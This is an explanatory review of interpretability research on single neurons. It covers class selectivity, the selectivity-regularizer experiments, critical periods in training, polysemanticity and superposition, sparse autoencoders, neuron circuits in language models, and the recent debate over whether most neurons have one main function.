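Singh and Krishna chose the 64 neurons by estimating how much a change in each one would affect the score. Three random groups of 64 neurons from the same layer recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. Using clean activations from a different scene made the reconstruction worse, which indicates that the 64 neurons carry information about the particular scene. The selective neurons mostly responded to the uneven spread of brightness values that speckle produces.

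Singh and Krishna tested whether the improvement depended on changes in the selective neurons by restoring the 64 neurons while holding the 36 selective ones at their values for the speckled input. About 96.5% of the improvement remained, so the model could recover much of the scene without any change in the neurons that responded most clearly to the noise.

This is strong evidence against choosing neurons to repair by what they respond to. It is weaker evidence about class-selective neurons, because speckle is a kind of damage, not a class the model has to recognise, and a neuron that responds to noise may carry little information about the image underneath. Holding a neuron at its speckled value also leaves it active, so the experiment tests whether the neuron has to change, not what the model would lose without it.

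## Whether networks need to learn selective neurons

Ablation can't show whether a network needed selective neurons to learn its task. It removes a neuron from a network whose other weights developed alongside it, so a drop in accuracy shows only that this network had come to depend on that neuron. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the same network might have learned the task equally well if training had discouraged selectivity from the start. A small drop is also hard to interpret, because other neurons may be redundant with the one removed.

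They therefore trained many networks to have higher or lower selectivity, and compared how well the networks classified new pictures.

### Adding selectivity to the training objective

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce its classification loss. Leavitt and Morcos added a regularizer to this loss:

training loss = −log(probability of the correct class) − α · (mean selectivity index)

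The mean is the whole-network average from the first section. The constant α sets the direction and strength of the pressure on selectivity. When α is negative, high selectivity raises the loss, so training suppresses it. A positive α does the opposite, so training promotes selectivity. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 and has a mean index of 0.35. With α at −1, its loss is 0.36 + 0.35 = 0.71. Lowering the mean index to 0.22 would reduce the loss to 0.58 if the probability stayed the same. Even if the probability fell to 0.62, the loss would still be below 0.71. The penalty can therefore reduce accuracy, and the experiment measures by how much.

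For each value of α, the researchers trained 20 networks from different random starting weights, or five for the larger ResNet50. They expected that suppressing selectivity would lower accuracy if networks need selective neurons, raise it if selectivity harms them, and leave it unchanged if selectivity is a by-product.

### Training with less selectivity

In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.57% after ordinary training to its highest average, 53.60%, at α = −1. The table gives results for three networks. Some selectivity values are approximate because Leavitt and Morcos report them as reduction factors.

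| Network and dataset | Mean index, ordinary training | Mean index, suppressed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
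| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

ResNet50's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet also improved, by more than 1 point. The gain in ResNet18 is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of α, since accuracy was significantly above the ordinary level at every tested value from −0.1 to −2.5. But once suppression pushed ResNet18's mean selectivity index below about 0.10, accuracy dropped progressively.

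A few neurons can be very selective even when the mean is low. Because the index is never negative, at most 18% of neurons can score above 0.5 when the mean is 0.09 (counting each layer equally), and at most about 2% can when it is 0.01. ResNet20 could therefore have kept a selective minority at a mean of 0.09, where suppressing selectivity did not reduce accuracy. At a mean of 0.01, where accuracy fell by 2 points, hardly any selective neurons can have remained, and the average neuron responded only about 2% more strongly to its preferred class than to the others.

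Such neurons can still support a classifier. For example, the two brightness neurons described earlier identify cats perfectly together but not separately. Leavitt and Morcos similarly suggest that correlations between neurons' activations may help later layers tell the classes apart.

A network could satisfy the regularizer without losing any information about class, because adding a constant to a neuron's activations can lower its selectivity index without changing the network's output. Such shifts can't fully explain the drop in the index, because precision and mutual information, which a constant shift doesn't affect, also fell in networks trained with the regularizer.

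Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment using d-prime, a measure that a constant shift doesn't affect, instead of the index. Suppressing d-prime again did much less harm than promoting it, but did not improve ResNet18's accuracy. The finding that networks can do without much of their selectivity therefore holds for both measures, while the 2-point improvement may be specific to the index.

The effect of suppressing selectivity also depended on the layer. Suppressing it in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Suppressing it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, over a narrow range of α, and made ResNet20 worse. Class selectivity seems least necessary in early layers, which fits the ablation results of Ranadive and colleagues.

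### Training with more selectivity

Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the weakest setting tested, α = 0.1. ResNet18's accuracy was 6 points lower at α = 2 than at α = −2, and it fell to about 25% at α = 5. Normally trained networks thus seem to have about as much selectivity as they can without losing accuracy, and ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet has somewhat too much.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the regularizer might be doing damage in some other way:

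- It might kill neurons. Many neurons in ResNet20 did go permanently silent as α increased. Replacing the ReLU with a variant that lets some negative values through revived all of them, but accuracy barely recovered. In ResNet18, almost no neurons died.
- It might produce neurons that respond to only a handful of pictures, which can score 1 on the index while being nearly useless. But at α = 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points, most of its neurons still responded to more than 80% of pictures.
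- It might lock each neuron into whichever class it happened to prefer at the start. In fact, nearly all neurons changed their preferred class at least once during training.

Phasing in the regularizer over the first five epochs (passes through the training pictures) slightly reduced the harm, but most of it remained. The reduction shows that some of the harm came from pushing the networks towards poor solutions early in training.

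### Whether the selectivity had moved elsewhere

The penalty applies to single neurons, so a network could in principle avoid it by spreading its selectivity over combinations of neurons, as the two brightness neurons do. If suppression only rearranged selectivity like this, the experiment would show that networks don't need selective neurons, but they might still need selective directions.

Leavitt and Morcos tested this in two ways. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which matches weighted combinations of neurons in one network to weighted combinations in another. It gives two layers a distance of 0 if one is a rotated version of the other. Even networks trained identically from different starting weights are some distance apart, so they used the distances between the 190 pairs among 20 suppressed networks as a baseline. They compared these with the distances between the 400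 pairs of one suppressed and one ordinary network.

The mixed pairs were further apart at every strength of suppression except the weakest in ResNet18, so suppression had done more than rotate the layers. But this test can't show what else changed, and it might not have been class selectivity.

In the second test, the researchers searched each layer directly for the rotation of its activations that gave the highest mean selectivity index. They found the rotation using one set of pictures and measured the index on another. They allowed only rotations because an unrestricted search would return the single most selective direction over and over.

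The rotated layers always scored higher than the actual neurons, as expected, since the rotations were chosen to maximize the score. But this maximum fell as suppression became stronger, so suppression had also reduced selectivity in combinations of neurons.

The second test may have underestimated how much selectivity was left in combinations. Rotated activations can be negative, but the index requires non-negative values, so the researchers shifted each direction up until its lowest value was zero. This shift lowers the index. Suppose a direction averages 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, but occasionally drops to −3. After the shift, the averages are 4 and 3, and the index is 0.14.

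In the last two convolutional layers, the maximum was nearly the same however strong the suppression was. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to the layers' closeness to the output. Each output neuron is class-selective and computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so a working classifier must have class-selective directions just before its output, even if no single neuron there is selective. The evidence from these layers is consistent with selectivity having moved from individual neurons to combinations of neurons.

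### Corrupted and adversarial pictures

In follow-up work, the same two researchers used the regularizer to test how selectivity affects a network's performance on altered pictures. Meta AI reports that networks with less selectivity were more accurate on pictures with blur, noise and similar distortions, but were easier to fool with adversarial examples. Promoting selectivity made networks harder to fool in this way.

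Part of the explanation seems to lie in the early layers. Activations in these layers varied along more independent directions in networks with less selectivity, and adversarial pictures increased the number of directions more than ordinary distortions did. In highly selective networks, the effect of changing a pixel varied more from neuron to neuron and from picture to picture. The researchers concluded that neurons in low-selectivity networks take part more consistently, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

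So a network that has to handle blurry photographs may benefit from less selectivity, while one that has to withstand deliberate attacks may benefit from more.

### What "neither necessary nor sufficient" covers

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual neurons is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for these networks to perform well. The experiments support this within limits.

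Class selectivity is not necessary in the sense that networks could reach the same accuracy, or nearly the same, with much less of it than they normally develop, although pushing it close to zero lowered ResNet20's accuracy by about 2 points. It is also not sufficient, since adding selectivity doesn't guarantee good performance.

The evidence comes from convolutional networks that classify small pictures. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge the results might reflect peculiarities of these standard datasets. All the experiments also controlled selectivity through two measures, the index and d-prime, that were strongly correlated across neurons (a rank correlation of 0.83 in ResNet18 and 0.90 in ResNet20).

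The conclusion applies only to class selectivity, and most feature selectivity remains untested. The vertical-edge neuron from the first section has an index of about 0.06, so the penalty would barely affect it. A network with a very low mean index could still be full of neurons that respond to edges, textures or shapes shared by many classes, and people might find those neurons easy to describe.

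Meta AI argues that if a network without cat neurons can recognise cats just as well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that networks trained with the regularizer may learn different solutions from ordinary networks, so an ordinary network may still depend on its cat neuron.

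### Why selective neurons appear at all

If networks don't need so much of their selectivity, it is puzzling why ordinary training produces it. Leavitt and Morcos left this question open, and both later helped study it. Ranadive and colleagues measured the selectivity of every feature map in ten ResNet-50 networks after each of 90 epochs of training on ImageNet.

They had expected selectivity to rise quickly and then level off, as accuracy does. It rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's modules, mostly within the first 2,000 batches, or roughly the first fifth of the training pictures. In the first three modules, it then fell over the next few epochs before settling at a lower level, while in the last module it stayed high. The final averages were between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two modules, about 0.4 in the third and about 0.7 in the fourth.

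The researchers then ablated feature maps at different stages of training. In the first and third modules, removing the most selective maps did more damage in the early epochs than later. The trend was less clear in the second module. Removing random maps did about the same damage throughout training. This suggests the networks relied on selective neurons more at the beginning than at the end.

But the pattern from the finished network held throughout training. In the first three modules, removing the most selective maps did less damage than removing random ones, even early in training, when the selective maps were at their most important. In the last module, removing the most selective maps did more damage.

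### Suppressing selectivity at different stages

To test whether the early rise matters, Ranadive and colleagues applied the regularizer to the first three modules at different times, using a strong penalty (α = −20).

| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start, and kept on | Accuracy much lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From the start, but only for four epochs | Accuracy recovered by about epoch 20 |
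| From any point between epochs 1 and 5, and kept on | Accuracy close to that of ordinary training |

Suppressing class selectivity was harmless if it began after the first epoch, even though the penalty was far stronger than those that damaged networks in the earlier study. The researchers conclude that selectivity is necessary during a critical period at the start of training, and that the selective neurons in the early and intermediate layers of a finished network are left over from that period.

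However, the network in the second row of the table missed the early rise in selectivity and still recovered once the penalty ended. Missing the rise therefore delays learning but does not permanently prevent the network from learning well. The word "critical" is accurate only for networks that remain under the penalty afterwards.

The harm also depended on the strength of the penalty. Applying it from the start of training made little difference at α = −1, which agrees with the results of Leavitt and Morcos, but did harm at −5 and much more at −10 and −20. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a classification loss of 6.9, and with α at −20, a mean index of 0.35 adds a penalty of 7. Lowering selectivity can then reduce the total loss about as much as learning the classes. Some of the damage might come from applying such a large penalty so early,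 rather than from lower selectivity itself. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help test this.

Promoting selectivity at the start didn't help either; it lowered accuracy whether done for the first four epochs or only the first. Changing selectivity in either direction also made the networks predict a few classes too often during the early epochs. This is surprising for the networks with suppressed selectivity, since one might expect unselective neurons to lead to more even predictions.

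Ranadive and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the early rise. Early in training, a network behaves almost like a linear calculation, and its early and late layers represent much the same things. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. A class-selective signal in an early layer could therefore reach the end of the network almost unchanged and provide a quick but rough way to classify pictures. As training continues, the layers take on more distinct roles and this shortcut becomes less useful.

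In support of this, they found that the first module's activations closely resembled those of the last module and the output layer during the first few epochs, but much less afterwards. The timing is consistent with their explanation, but the similarity doesn't show that later layers used the selective signals, and the researchers call the explanation speculation.

In the smaller networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, the early rise appeared only in the last two modules, although strong suppression from the start still lowered accuracy. The researchers caution that networks trained on language might behave differently. Transformers also have skip connections, so similar shortcuts are possible, but these experiments covered only ResNets trained on images.

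## Whether one neuron stands for one thing

Neuron 55 in GoogLeNet's layer 4e responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. *Feature Visualization* reported this in 2017, alongside much clearer pictures of wheels and dogs, and concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. It suggested studying directions instead, but said that nobody knew how to find the meaningful ones. It also reported that random directions often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons.

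The selectivity index can be high even for a neuron that responds to unrelated things. A neuron that is equally active for 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some of them cats and others cars, and inactive for the rest still scores 0.96.

### Polysemantic neurons

Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic, and those that respond to one coherent thing are called monosemantic. In 2020, *Zoom In* made a neuron that responds to both cats and cars the standard polysemantic example. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists others that Dreyer and colleagues found in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

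The clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with numbers, so whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on how hard someone looks for a common theme. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, sets a stricter standard. Two distinct concepts must each activate the neuron strongly, and changing those activations must affect the network's behaviour for both. Pictures alone can't meet this standard. For the cat and car neuron, one would have to show that the network uses the neuron's responses to both cats and cars.

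### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping directions. For example, a network with two neurons, A and B, could represent cats, cars and pianos by activating only A for a cat, only B for a car, and both for a piano. The next layer could then recover the three features with three weighted sums, each followed by a ReLU.

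| Picture | A | B | Cat: A − B | Car: B − A | Piano: A + B − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Piano | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first four rows, the activations correctly identify what is in the picture, although there are more features than neurons. Neuron A is polysemantic, since it responds to both cats and pianos, and nobody could tell which of the two is present without also looking at B. In the last row, a picture with both a cat and a car produces the same activations as a piano, so the two neurons can't distinguish these cases.

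This confusion is uncommon if the features are rare. If a cat appears in 1% of pictures and a car in 1%, independently, the network confuses the pair with a piano in only one picture in 10,000. If each appears in half of all pictures, the error affects a quarter of them. Superposition should therefore be most useful for features that seldom occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic forced a very small network into superposition by giving it 400 features to represent and only 30 neurons.

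If large networks do this too, the mix of things a neuron responds to may be arbitrary. In the example, cats and pianos share neuron A only because there was room, so we would learn nothing about how the network processes either one, even from a complete list of what activates A.

### Sparse autoencoders

This reasoning persuaded much of the field to stop describing neurons and look for the features underneath. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron, the network's most natural unit of computation, was "not a natural unit for human understanding". It turned to sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks trained on the activations of the network under study. An autoencoder of this kind computes

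f = ReLU(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

Here x is the list of activations, W is a table of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. The result f is much longer than x, often eight times as long or more. Researchers train the autoencoder to rebuild x from f while keeping most entries of f at zero, so a few entries have to account for each input. They then interpret the entries of f instead of the neurons.

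In the example with cats, cars and pianos, an ideal sparse autoencoder would learn the last three columns of the table. It would rebuild the activations by adding (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a car and (1, 1) for a piano. Three entries with one meaning each would replace the ambiguous neuron A.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that sparse autoencoders in practice reconstruct activations imperfectly, leaving an error that nobody can interpret. One feature may also split into several, and the features can themselves be polysemantic. Using sparse autoencoders to follow a model through training also takes extra computing, whereas its neurons are there from the start.

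### Language models have no fixed classes

By this time, most interpretability research had also moved from image classifiers to language models. The selectivity index is hard to apply to language models because, unlike image classifiers, they don't come with labelled classes. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) at every position in any kind of text, and treating each possible token as a class would give many thousands of classes, including "the" and the comma. Researchers can supply their own labels, as they did with sentiment and parts of speech, but the index then measures selectivity only for those labels.

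Negative activations are another obstacle. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(gate) · value

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The activation is close to zero when the gate is strongly negative, whatever the value is, and has the same sign as the value when the gate is positive. Researchers therefore often treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles" that may have different functions.

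The simplest replacement for class averages is to read the text that activates a neuron most. This has the same weakness as looking at top-activating pictures, because a reader can usually find some theme. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed a way to test such readings. They gave one language model excerpts with the neuron's activations marked, and it wrote a short description. A model given only the description then predicted the neuron's activations on text, and the description was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real values. A vague or wrong description scores badly even if it sounds plausible, and few neurons had descriptions that scored well.

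A simpler version is now common. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a model describes a neuron's top-activating text, then uses the description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. An experimental network that allows few neurons to be active at once averaged 0.866 over 100 neurons. This was 43% higher than an ordinary network with similar performance, which implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary network. Automation has also made it practical to describe every neuron in a large model. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with descriptions about as good as a human expert's on automated measures.

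Another measure looks at a neuron's output. The neurons discussed here sit in the parts of a transformer called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. The layers of a transformer share a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each neuron adds to it

activation × output vector

The output vector is a fixed list of weights. Researchers compare it with the vector the model uses to score each possible next token. If the neuron strongly favours a handful of tokens, a few of these similarities stand far out from the rest. Excess kurtosis measures this:

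excess kurtosis = average of ((similarity − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens. For 49,950 of them, the similarities follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and for the other 50 the similarity is 0.3. The excess kurtosis is then about 33, because raising deviations to the fourth power gives those 50 tokens far more weight.

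### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Class selectivity, top-activating text and automated descriptions all concern what makes a neuron fire. The output vector determines what the neuron contributes when it fires, and the same neuron can look quite different depending on whether one examines what makes it fire or what it contributes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron activates when a prompt asks about a certain password-cracking tool and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic. The automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

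Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, interpreted the output vectors of many neurons and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts.

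The 1% is a share of sampled cases and concerns what a neuron adds at one moment, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to one kind of text. The "John" neuron passes the test because its contribution is a name. It would not satisfy someone who wanted neurons to stand for people, because it covers both an evangelist and a piece of software.

Selecting neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute has some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons selected this way generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

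### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers had mostly built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features because they assumed that a circuit of neurons would have to be far larger. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are", and "The parent", which it should continue with "is".

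They measured how much the model preferred the right verb form to the wrong one. To find the neurons responsible, they multiplied the difference in each neuron's activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the preference, and kept the highest scorers. They then fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

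Each term measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb, and the baseline is that preference with every neuron fixed at its average. If the full model scores 4.0, the baseline 0.5 and the circuit 3.8, the faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.94. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving the rest alone, to check how much the model needs the circuit.

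A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, though the circuit counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, they mostly used the MLP's outputs, which combine the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits built from these outputs needed about 100 times as many parts as circuits built from the activations. Second, they used a noisier method to estimate each neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues replaced it with one that treats the nonlinearities as fixed multipliers, which closed the remaining gap.

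In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the state, the intermediate step, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

These results are more relevant to step 3 of the argument for selective neurons, that the network uses them, than to whether each neuron stands for one thing. All 200 neurons in a circuit could be polysemantic and still help with verbs. The verb test was also limited to short sentences built from four templates.

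### Neurons that recur in different models

If a neuron's mixture of features is arbitrary, a separately trained network is unlikely to repeat it. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used this idea to sort neurons in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran the same inputs through two models, correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, and called two neurons "Rosetta Neurons" if they were each other's best match. They compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and image models with up to 5 billion.

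The number of shared neurons grew more slowly than the models did:

shared neurons = c · (all neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only four times as many shared ones, so the fraction of neurons that are shared falls to 40% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend.

The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew. In the Pythia family of language models, the average excess kurtosis of the shared neurons' output vectors rose with model size, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero. For the image models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the images had a single coherent visual feature in common. In larger models, the answer was yes more often for shared neurons and less often for the rest.

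They explain both trends by assuming that features compete for neurons. Rank the features by importance, so that feature r is worth r^−β to the network, with β above 1. Let s be how cleanly any single neuron captures a feature. Making a blurred feature cleaner helps a lot and polishing a clean one helps little, so the benefit grows with log(1 + s), and the total amount of s is limited by the number of neurons N. The best allocation is

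s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and s = 0 for the rest

The cut-off r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If β is 2 and the cut-off is at feature 100, feature 50 has an s of 3. With four times as many neurons, the cut-off moves to feature 200 and feature 50 has an s of 15. Twice as many features now stand out in a neuron, the ones that already did are cleaner, and a long tail remains in superposition. The theory fits the measurements well, but it assumes superposition, so the fit is weak evidence that superposition is the cause.

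One shared neuron, in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, detected JavaScript very well. Dravid and colleagues used its activation alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected, was 0.98. Random selection scored 0.06, and an unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. This is only one neuron, though, and it was picked as an illustration.

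### The claim that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much broader claim that most neurons in modern networks are understandable and that the field misread its own best examples. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, but no longer believes that paper's account of superposition.

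*Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored the car feature in a form that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that fits the description.

On this account, GoogLeNet's last layers were uninterpretable because of an ordinary failure of training, made worse by weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated things. This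 directly challenges the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together. The original neuron 55 still responds to cats and cars, but the retraining calls into question how much that neuron reveals about networks in general.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that start with one meaning and extend it during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

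The essay's preliminary estimate for language models, based on Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Bills and colleagues' project, which Cammarata started, had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for success have changed since then, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

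Cammarata gives several caveats for the 90% figure. It depends on how weak an activation one counts, since a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. It also depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether the same idiom in two languages does. And it counts poles separately, so a neuron that represents one thing when positive and an unrelated thing when negative would count as two clean poles. Cammarata asks readers to treat the number as a rough guide, which seems right because it rests mainly on a judgement about what belongs together.

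### Goodfire's companion study

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurements that the essay mostly lacks. The paper examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so Tigges and colleagues concentrated on strong activations. They traced which earlier neurons drove each one and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

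They also tested written descriptions of the neurons:

- A model that saw only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired after switching the neuron off.
- Research agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

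The 95% is the least impressive of these, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "American geography" might separate Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" does. The repair test is harder to pass because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires at each token, and it also checks the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

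### A polysemantic background or mostly one job

Dravid and colleagues report that a growing majority of neurons remain unselective, while Goodfire reports that most neurons have one main function. They disagree partly because they measured different things.

Excess kurtosis measures only a neuron's direct effect on the next token. Many neurons work mainly by influencing later neurons, and such a neuron would score near zero even if it had one clear function. Some useful neurons have no topic. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on neurons that regulate how confident a model's predictions are. Goodfire's method follows a neuron's effects through the network, so it can account for such functions. It is also more lenient, because activations on very different texts can count as one mode if they have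 similar causes and effects.

A neuron without a counterpart in another model may also still respond to only one thing. If one network has a single neuron for cars and another has separate neurons for sports cars and vans, these neurons may not match, even though each is easy to describe. But this doesn't explain the image results, in which GPT-5.4 examined the top-activating images for unshared neurons and found a coherent theme less often as models grew. Because those images were chosen for strong activations, Goodfire's focus on strong activations doesn't resolve the conflict.

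The two studies also used different models. Dravid and colleagues measured kurtosis in several older families of language models, while Goodfire studied a recent mixture-of-experts model. Dravid and colleagues call their measures proxies, useful for comparing groups of neurons but not for estimating what share is monosemantic. Running both methods on the same neurons would show how much of the disagreement remains when the models are the same.

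Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers, so the pressure to compress is far greater there. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, networks may compress features, but it doesn't follow that individual neurons mix them.

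### Objections to the new results

The sparsity result came from one model and looks less striking in others. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

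Goodfire's figure also left out a block of neurons that is active for every token. With that block included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% the original figure implies.

If the router sends a block of neurons only certain kinds of token, those neurons will look selective for those tokens whatever they do. When inneratom-ai checked for this effect in two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens into groups with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The result may not apply to the model Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether it does.

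These numbers are a problem for step 4, the move from describing single neurons to explaining the network. Even if all 286,000 neurons had short, accurate descriptions, nobody could read them all to understand one token. A circuit for a narrow task is far smaller, but it explains only that task. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable parts, but has shifted over the past year towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

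The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should be judged by whether it predicts what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The paper suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Goodfire's agents wrote new passages to activate a neuron, but they were looking for more of what the description predicted. An unexpected second function is more likely to show up in text written without the description in mind.
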